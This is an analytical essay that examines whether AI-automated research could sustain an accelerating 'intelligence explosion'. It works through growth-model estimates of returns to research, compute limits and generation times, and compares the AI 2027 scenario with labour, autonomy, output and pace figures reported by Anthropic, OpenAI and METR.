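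Some research needs few chips, because prompting, brief additional training and the programs that surround a model can all improve it without a large training run. Eth and Davidson even consider a return to AI systems that people or other AIs design explicitly instead of training. The history of the field counts against that, since methods that make heavy use of compute have repeatedly outperformed methods that rely on human insight. They reply that compute grew much faster than the number of researchers throughout that history, and that full automation would reverse this.

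Forethought argues that sceptics have to show that compute limits every route, because a company needs only one that works. This argument puts too much weight on the number of routes. A method that needs few chips may still run out of improvements quickly, and the scenario requires a route that leads all the way to superintelligence.

Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research by a factor of 10 to 32, a difference of only a factor of three. A hundred-thousandfold increase gives a speed-up of 20 to 316. A shortage of compute would therefore matter much more late in an acceleration than at the start. Forethought bases its guess mainly on the view that unlimited superhuman labour must be able to speed up research more than tenfold. For this it draws on conversations with AI researchers and cites Kokotajlo and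 Lifland's survey, so the guess shouldn't count as independent support for the multipliers in AI 2027.

### What companies spend on experiments

Companies' spending records show how much they currently value experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared each company's total with the estimated cost of training the models it released.

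| Company and period of spending | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are uncertain, and they measure spending rather than operations. Chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments make up a smaller share of the computing than of the cost. Still, a similar pattern at three companies of very different sizes suggests that experiments are hard to do without. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on experiments than on final runs even though they can copy ideas from the leaders.

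Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute outside the final runs was a third as large as the runs themselves, but in these figures it was three to nine times as large. Part of the gap comes from a difference in definition, since these figures include synthetic data and unreleased models. An error in the ratio could bias their estimate of σ unless it were the same for every company in every year. The ratio differs almost threefold among these companies, and nobody has published how it has changed since 2014.

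For AI 2027, the spending figures suggest a tighter limit than Dean's forecast does. He assumes that the leading company relieves the shortage by moving compute from training to experiments. In his forecast, experiments use a tenth as much compute as training runs in 2024 and 1.75 times as much in late 2027. If final runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research budget in 2024, a real company has much less training compute to move than he assumes.

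## Checking whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Automation can make research much faster at first without starting a lasting acceleration. Suppose a company replaces its researchers with AI systems, and its software then improves ten times as fast. Each improvement adds research labour, but it also makes further ideas harder to find. If the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty, progress keeps getting faster even without more chips or people. If it doesn't, progress gradually slows.

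Rapid progress doesn't show whether the acceleration can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease, to describe the difference. When the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. A company can make rapid progress without ever crossing that threshold, and it can also cross it before anyone notices an acceleration.

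### The growth model

Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how much it improves per unit of time. E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their skill and speed. λ is the parallelisation exponent, and β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. If β is 1 and E stays the same, this rate halves each time software quality doubles.

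After full automation, better software means more research labour, whereas a human staff doesn't grow when its software improves. Chan and colleagues set E = kA, which makes labour (E) proportional to the level of software (A), with k a constant. This assumption is reasonable for efficiency gains, which let the same chips run more copies. For capability gains, it means that doubling software quality is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also assumes this proportionality.

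Replacing E with kA gives

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of quality doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the rate by 2^β. Economists usually write the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If the condition holds, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves at an accelerating rate without additional chips.

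### Estimates of r

If software quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. If quality doubled twice for each doubling of effort, for example, r is 2.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for three subfields of AI. It measured research effort by the number of published papers, although Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The first two intervals include values below 1, at which the acceleration would die away. For comparison, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes an earlier estimate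 of 0.83 for computer chess.

Papers are a poor measure of the work that goes into language models, since much of it happens inside companies that publish little. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method with data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They put the growth of compute spending at 1.3 a year, of staff at 0.85 and of software efficiency at 1.1, all in natural logarithms (1.1 means a threefold increase). Compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so

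r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96.

This is just below the threshold, but the result depends heavily on how fast software efficiency grows, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho later estimated, instead of threefold, r would be 2.0.

Both methods also use data from years when companies kept buying chips. If the number of chips available for experiments stops growing, additional AI researchers increase only the labour part of research effort. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, when labour can partly replace compute, this cuts r to about a third. The central estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of its interval from 3.21 to only 1.07. Whether the acceleration can sustain itself therefore depends at least as much on the compute limits as on r itself.

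The medians in AI 2027's takeoff forecast imply a much stronger feedback. Between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, cumulative research effort grows from 15 human-only years to 33.75, or by a factor of 2.25, while the progress multiplier rises tenfold. In the growth model, the multiplier is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power r, which gives

r = ln 10 / ln 2.25 = 2.8.

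The same calculation gives about 1.6 for the last step, to artificial superintelligence. These values already allow for limited experiment compute, so the right comparison is with Ho and Whitfill's reduced figures, which are mostly below 1. Part of the gap arises because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect large gains from AI that chooses experiments better than any human, and no historical estimate of r can include those gains.

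### How quickly progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Their calculation then goes as follows.

1. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or 76%, as long as the one before.
3. Making progress ten times as fast takes log₂(10) / 0.39 = 8.5 doublings, which they round up to 9.
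4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about how long software improvements currently take to double the efficiency of training.

The total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) = 17 months.

By then software would be about 500 times as good as at the start. The table repeats the calculation with other values.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
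|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 1.21 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 87% | 31 months |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% | Never |
| 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 115% | Never |

Lowering λ to 1.21 brings r down to 1.2, the bottom of the range of central estimates, and nearly doubles the time. With r at 0.8, progress slows from the beginning and falls to half its initial speed after about 30 months.

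The value of 1.40 for λ is suspect, because λ should probably not exceed 1. The second row shows that if λ is lowered to 1 and r stays at 1.39, the acceleration takes only six months longer. But if β stayed at 1.01 instead, r would fall to 0.99 and there would be no acceleration. Historical data constrain r, the ratio of λ to β, better than either parameter separately, so it makes more sense to keep r fixed than β.

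The 17-month figure also leaves out the jump in speed when millions of AI researchers first replace a few thousand people, because Chan and colleagues start from today's pace. If automation instantly made software progress 25 times as fast, as in AI 2027, the first doubling would take five or six days, and a further tenfold acceleration would take about three weeks. A scenario's timing can therefore depend much more on the initial multiplier than on the exact value of r.

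### What could bias r

The estimates come from a period when computing power grew rapidly. If much of the measured progress came from algorithms that help mainly at large scale, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues list this among the reasons existing estimates may be too high.

The estimates also measure the efficiency of training, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of running models. Nobody knows whether research effort improves the two at similar rates. Measuring capability directly would be better in principle, since endless copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would contribute little to research. But it is unclear whether this would raise or lower r. A small gain in intelligence might help research as much as adding many researchers, which would raise r, but intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly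 than efficiency, which would lower it.

Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates cover pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, but leave out later training and the programs that help a model use tools. Ho and Whitfill also point out that researchers borrow ideas from outside their own subfield or company. The transformer, for example, uses a technique called residual connections that owes much to work on computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside AI companies, so counting it would mean fewer doublings of effort for the same progress, and therefore a higher r.

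The data on software quality are also weak. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume steady progress, although the arrival of models trained to reason at length may have sped it up.

The equation itself may fail at these speeds, because economists have tested it only against slow growth and it sets no limit on how much work can be done in parallel. Since software can't improve forever, r must eventually fall below 1. The acceleration would hardly matter if that happened after two doublings, but it would be enormous if it happened after twenty.

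Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments would now help more than further analysis of the same history. They suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to groups of researchers and measuring how much each group improves the software. This would show how well people can find new algorithms with few chips. Even so, almost no one outside the leading companies could carry out the largest training runs.

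### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. It reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for the much stronger claim that capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. A self-sustaining acceleration could begin before research is fully automated, because AI systems already do part of the research.

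Their condition follows the loop from better algorithms to more capable models, from more capable models to more research, and from more research back to better algorithms. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × elasticity of research effort to AI capabilities × elasticity of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

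The return to research is r in the simpler model. Chan and colleagues in effect assume that the other two terms multiply to 1 under full automation. The product can be lower while humans still do some of the work, because a better model may have little effect on the tasks that people still do.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that the acceleration can sustain itself if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came out. The feedback is therefore about 60% as strong as it would need to be. Over ten points, gains of 9% would multiply research productivity by 2.4, compared with 4 for gains of 15%.

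The paper adds that the gain per point has been rising, so the feedback could become strong enough in the near future. In a note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. Their caution seems right, because an error of less than a factor of two in either the 9% or the 15% would reverse the result. The calculation is still useful, because AI companies could measure and publish most of its inputs.

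Even if the product rose above 1, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, which could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training consists of two processes, each using half the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The compute needed falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.005, so training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on the improved process gains almost nothing. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

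An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might become extremely good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as quickly at work that is harder to judge. Progress in algorithms would then meet the condition for sustaining itself, but a scenario that describes superintelligence in every field needs a further argument that broader abilities would improve as quickly.

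### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI replaces the single r with separate returns to efficiency (how much AI labour the chips supply) and to capability (how much of the research AI can do at all). Both have to exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the AI workforce grows but research is held up by the tasks that humans still have to do. If only capability improves fast enough, the company spreads nearly the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

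Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year, again in natural logarithms, by research staff growth of 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07. The 0.92 combines four published estimates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17. The lowest alone would give a return of 0.1, and the highest 1.36.

Estimating capability takes more steps, because nobody has a list of all AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. Together, these estimates give a return of 3.45.

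| Return | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | Lower of the two | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations in which both returns exceed 1 when the inputs vary over ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. He finds more robustly that the efficiency return is the lower of the two, as it is in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

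The capability estimate is probably less secure than its high value suggests. It assumes that the 96 tasks METR uses to test AI models have the same distribution of lengths as the tasks AI researchers do, and that a model can do every task up to some length and none longer. But a two-hour task that requires good judgment may be harder for AI than a two-day programming job. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute, which makes an explosion look too easy, and the possibility that AI chooses research directions better than any human, which makes an explosion look too hard.

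### Delays between rounds of improvement

The growth equation assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would take only 4.5 / (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. Software quality would therefore become infinite two months after progress became ten times as fast. No one expects that, so the model must fail before then.

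The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), examines where the prediction of infinite progress in a finite time fails. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of λ/β. Both cross 1 at the same point, and both happen to be 1.39 for Chan and colleagues' values.) In practice, AI improves in rounds, in which researchers design a change, train or adjust a model, and then put the new model to work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. A finite number of rounds can improve AI only by a finite amount, however large each improvement is. Reaching infinity in a finite time therefore requires infinitely many rounds, which is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

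For example, if the rounds last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, they take 4 years in total. If they last 1 year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit. If rounds have any minimum length, even a day, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time.

Growth can be extremely fast without ever becoming infinite. Ord considers a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, growth is faster than any exponential, yet quality is finite at every date. The standard equation can't represent this case, because in it all growth faster than exponential leads to infinity. Ord argues that fast but finite growth of this kind is normal once rounds have a minimum length.

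The delay also changes the 17-month result. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, while a large training run can last three months or more. If the company can upgrade its AI workforce only once every three months, and the starting pace and the values of λ and β stay the same, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 27 months instead of 17. More frequent upgrades would reduce the difference, and companies can make some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, in hours. Ord doubts that those improvements could go far without changes to the model itself.

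He finds it plausible that progress will go through four phases. It begins at a human pace, then accelerates as automation shortens each round. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a fast but steady exponential rate, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some limit. If so, a measurement that shows acceleration may come from the second phase and give little indication of how long the acceleration will last.

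Ord similarly concludes that no estimate of the feedback over a limited range can confirm or rule out growth to infinity without strong assumptions about the equation, because the outcome depends on the whole path. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but he would also want to know how the elasticity is changing and how far companies can shorten their rounds. He suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for training on tasks with checkable answers.

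### Faster progress without an explosion

If r is below 1, the feedback still speeds up progress. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates by how much, assuming that companies keep adding compute at a constant exponential rate. Under that assumption, growth in compute expands and improves the AI workforce faster than companies can hire people, and better software adds to that workforce.

The second gain is proportional to

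1 / (1 − r).

If r is 0.5, an initial 1% improvement in software leads to another 0.5%, which leads to 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. The feedback therefore doubles the effect of every other source of growth. At 0.8 it multiplies the effect by 5, and at 0.9 by 10, so an estimate of r just below 1 is no reason to expect slow progress. If the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues measured stayed at 60% of the threshold, the same calculation would give a long-run factor of 2.5.

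With Davidson's quick best guesses for the inputs, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast, and AI progress as a whole about 2.1 times as fast if software accounts for half of it. Software progress keeps this pace for as long as compute keeps growing. The software multiplier in AI 2027 is far higher, at 25-fold, but it is the speed immediately after full automation. In the growth model with r below 1 and fixed compute, an initial burst of that kind fades.

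A speed-up that cannot sustain itself may still take a long time to fade. Suppose automation makes software progress 25 times as fast overnight, and λ and β then have the values in the last row of the earlier table, which give an r of 0.8. The pace falls from the first day and returns to today's level after about 29 months. But in the first year alone, software doubles in quality about 17 times, which would take six and a half years at today's pace. That is a 150,000-fold improvement, and there may not be room for one that large. If there is, and the initial multiplier is right, a scenario can fit years of progress into one year even though its feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

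## Comparing the assumptions with what AI companies report

AI companies now publish figures relevant to a scenario's assumptions. These cover labour (how much AI agents work), autonomy (how much they do without human help), output (such as code and experiments), and the pace at which the companies' models improve. A high figure for one does not imply a high figure for the next. An agent can run all day and still need constant correction. A company can merge eight times as much code without getting eight times the value from it, and more code speeds up progress only if a lack of code was slowing it down.

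### Labour

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of a superhuman coder, a company with 1,000 researchers would need to run the same number of agents. AI 2027's company runs 200,000 copies in March 2027, nearly seven times Anthropic's number. Anthropic's figure is plausible given its chips, since 6% of the chips it had at the end of 2025 could have run about 24,000 copies of the large model that Dean assumes.

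The gap in labour is much wider than the gap in the number of agents. The scenario's 200,000 copies are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, or 1.5 million working at normal speed. If each of Anthropic's agents did as much as one engineer, together they would do a fiftieth as much work. The true ratio could be higher or lower, because the count does not show how long agents spend waiting for programs to finish, or how many of them only check others' work.

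OpenAI measures running time instead. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation in mid-August. Since 3.1 × 8 is 24.8 hours, this amounts to about one agent running day and night for each member of staff. The investor Tunguz (2026) asks whether a threefold gain is just an AI working 24 hours while a human works eight. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents. A slow agent adds more to it than a fast one doing the same job.

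AI 2027 assumes a company with 200,000 AI copies and about 1,700 human researchers, or about 118 copies per researcher. Running around the clock, the copies would supply about 353 agent-workdays per human workday, 114 times OpenAI's figure. To reach that by March 2027, OpenAI's ratio would have to double every four to five weeks. OpenAI's figures don't establish growth that fast. Before June, its agents' total running time was below that of human labour, so the ratio had at least tripled by mid-August, but a tripling over that period is only one doubling about every seven weeks. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are much closer to the scenario's 200,000 copies, so that number is plausible, but the speed and skill the scenario assumes are much further from anything the companies report.

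The two companies' figures are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI's research organisation has 3,000 people, as assumed earlier, 3.1 agent-workdays each would mean about 3,100 agents running at any moment, a tenth of Anthropic's number. Anthropic probably doesn't use ten times as many agents for the same work. Its count includes engineering outside research and may include agents that are waiting, while OpenAI's covers most but not all use of coding agents. Until both companies define a working agent in the same way, a difference of less than about tenfold between either figure and a scenario's assumption means little.

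The assumptions can also be checked against spending. The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In Dean's forecast, the leading company spends $1.2 billion on running AI researchers in the first quarter of 2027, or about $7,800 a day for each of its 1,700 human researchers. The median OpenAI researcher's use is about a thirteenth of that amount and the 90th percentile's is close to it, although a dollar buys less computing at customer prices than at cost.

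Converting that spending into researchers gives an implausibly high number. At the earlier price of $60 per million output tokens, which includes the accompanying input, $600 buys 10 million output tokens. At Chan and colleagues' central rate of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, the median OpenAI researcher would have the equivalent of twenty researchers working for them. OpenAI describes its system as a research intern that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and does not claim anything like a twentyfold increase in research labour. The token method appears to overstate considerably the workforce that the agents of 2026 provide.

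### Autonomy

Anthropic estimates that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL3, it does large portions of the task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

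Epoch AI developed the scale and a list of more than sixty tasks that make up AI research. It based the list on a literature review and brainstorming, and calls it a first attempt. Anthropic then rated its own work using Slack messages and other internal records, and it discloses in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its own models made the ratings. If those models misjudged how much help an agent had, the 26% could be wrong. The rise from 1% would be less distorted if the models made the same mistakes every month. A rise that large is hard to attribute to rating errors alone, but the exact level deserves little confidence.

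The share that AI leads also leaves the speed-up undetermined. Suppose the percentages refer to the time the work would take people without AI. If the 26% needed no human time at all and everything else went at the old speed, research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with most of the remainder. If the AI-led work took a tenth of the usual human time, the collaborative 64% took half and the other 10% was unchanged, the total would fall to

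0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.446,

which is a speed-up of 2.2. Anthropic hasn't published how much human time each level saves, so both results are compatible with its figure. Neither allows for waiting on experiments.

OpenAI's evidence on autonomy comes from tasks that its researchers actually gave to agents. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but over the last six months more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't separate interventions that were one-line clarifications from those that were rescues. The figure also leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which may well be the less structured ones, where human judgment matters most.

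AI 2027's later milestones depend on that judgment. High-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a more direct test. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had pursued an unproductive direction, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion above the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. On another 127 moments, where the human's choice had been strong, it rated the model's suggestion higher only about 20% of the time. The first result therefore mostly reflects the models' ability to catch mistakes. As Anthropic acknowledges, it doesn't show that Claude chooses research directions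 better than the staff do.

Agents can do better when a problem comes with a score. In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions from unpublished papers, with no such score to guide them. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected the result in both cases. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but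 they show that an agent can do nearly all the labour on a project without contributing usable research.

### Output

Code is easy to count, so companies report a lot about it. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

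The 80% is the share of new code attributed to Claude, not the share of human work that AI has replaced. Much of that code might not exist without AI. The remaining fifth includes code that other programs generated and work by Claude that the company's records failed to attribute. If people still wrote a fifth of eight times as much code, they would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024, which is unlikely at a company whose engineers increasingly direct and review.

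Some of the work certainly would not have been done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes count as four years of labour, but they did not put Anthropic four years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, because nobody there was going to spend four years on them. Adding up such estimates would produce a large number of researcher-years but would be a poor guide to the pace of research.

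Outside the AI companies, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At JetBrains, heavier use of agents brought few extra commits. These studies cover ordinary software development, where a release may wait for customers, managers or legal review. An AI laboratory can put an internal tool to use the same day, so more of its gains in coding may turn into results.

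Anthropic has nonetheless found delays of its own. Human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and employees now generate far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute also grew substantially over that period, so agents can't account for the whole increase. The most useful evidence from OpenAI may be that researchers post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and that one team has stopped holding its help sessions because attendance fell. This suggests agents are removing an actual delay in research, although nobody has measured how much time it saves.

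Employees' estimates are higher than any of these measures support. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. By October, staff who used the most capable internal model put their productivity at around twelve times the level without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, for its vague and coarse questions, and because people are known to struggle to give calibrated answers. Even if the October estimate is accurate, a twelvefold gain on one person's tasks would not make the company twelve times as fast.

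### Pace

Kokotajlo and Lifland's progress multiplier describes how quickly AI improves, so the closest test of it is the measured pace of improvement. For eleven weeks up to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's records on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

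The estimate relies on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method and reports that it can detect rapid accelerations. Anthropic's version adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's because too few results connect these benchmarks to the public ones.

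Scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stresses that this share is uncertain.

AI 2027's multipliers give the pace of algorithmic progress, so comparing them with METR's figure requires converting them to the overall pace of progress. The conversion averages each multiplier with 1, which represents compute growing at its usual rate.

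| Time in AI 2027 | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Late 2026 | 2 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 |

A pace of 1.9 in October 2026 is close to the scenario's level for January 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), by the blogger thezvi, therefore places Anthropic several months ahead of AI 2027. But the scenario's multipliers include only the effect of AI. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, its contribution is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, which is between the scenario's values for late 2026 and January 2027. Anthropic would then be on schedule or slightly ahead. METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 covers every row of the table except the first, so it is compatible with the scenario but too wide to confirm its timing.

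It is harder to explain how Anthropic got so much acceleration from so little autonomous labour. In the scenario, reaching an overall pace of 2.5 takes the equivalent of 1.5 million expert coders. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI contributes mainly by assisting them, not by working fully autonomously. Perhaps a modest amount of AI help speeds up research more than Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed, which would make their later multipliers look low. Or METR may have credited AI with progress that had other causes. Which explanation is right matters more for the rest of the scenario than whether Anthropic is three months early.

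#### Reasons to doubt the doubling

METR lists several caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved less at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. But that baseline already includes some help from AI, so the speed-up relative to research without any AI could be larger than the index suggests.

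The estimated acceleration can depend as much on the starting date chosen for the faster trend as on the data. In estimates from the spring of 2026, growth in Anthropic's index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9, if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5. If it began with Opus 4.6, released in February, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second trend was based on very few models. METR could use several more, including three that Anthropic trained between July and October and had not released.

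Those unreleased models explain part of the disagreement with people who see no acceleration. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7, and the newer models raised it to 1.9. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise stayed on trend. Epoch AI's public index, which tracks the best model from any company, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no doubling comparable to Anthropic's. Both results can be right, because one company can speed up without the frontier speeding up as much, and the public index misses unreleased models.

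In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) looks for the acceleration in what models can do and finds that their results on real research tasks from OpenAI are flat. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who infers fast progress from rising token use, because a company whose agents were transforming research ought to see them improve at research. However, OpenAI's records of its researchers' own requests show rising success rates. Those records may overstate the agents' ability, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate, but a fixed set of difficult tasks can hide improvement until models can finish some of them. Naam also wrote in September, before METR's data were public.

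The AI 2027 team also reviewed its own predictions early in 2026, and judged that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on track. That period overlaps with only the first three months of the acceleration METR measured, so the scenario could have been too fast for 2025 and about right for 2026. But agreement on one multiplier in October doesn't make up for the earlier shortfall, because a company can improve at the rate the scenario gives for late 2026 while its models are still less capable than the scenario's.

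METR's range is harder to reconcile with forecasts of little benefit from AI assistance. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the slow-corporation argument, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The low end of METR's range is at the top of that forecast.

#### The companies' own views

OpenAI writes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but expects the overall pace to lag behind its figures for code and experiments. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but adds that it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds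 up the company's research.

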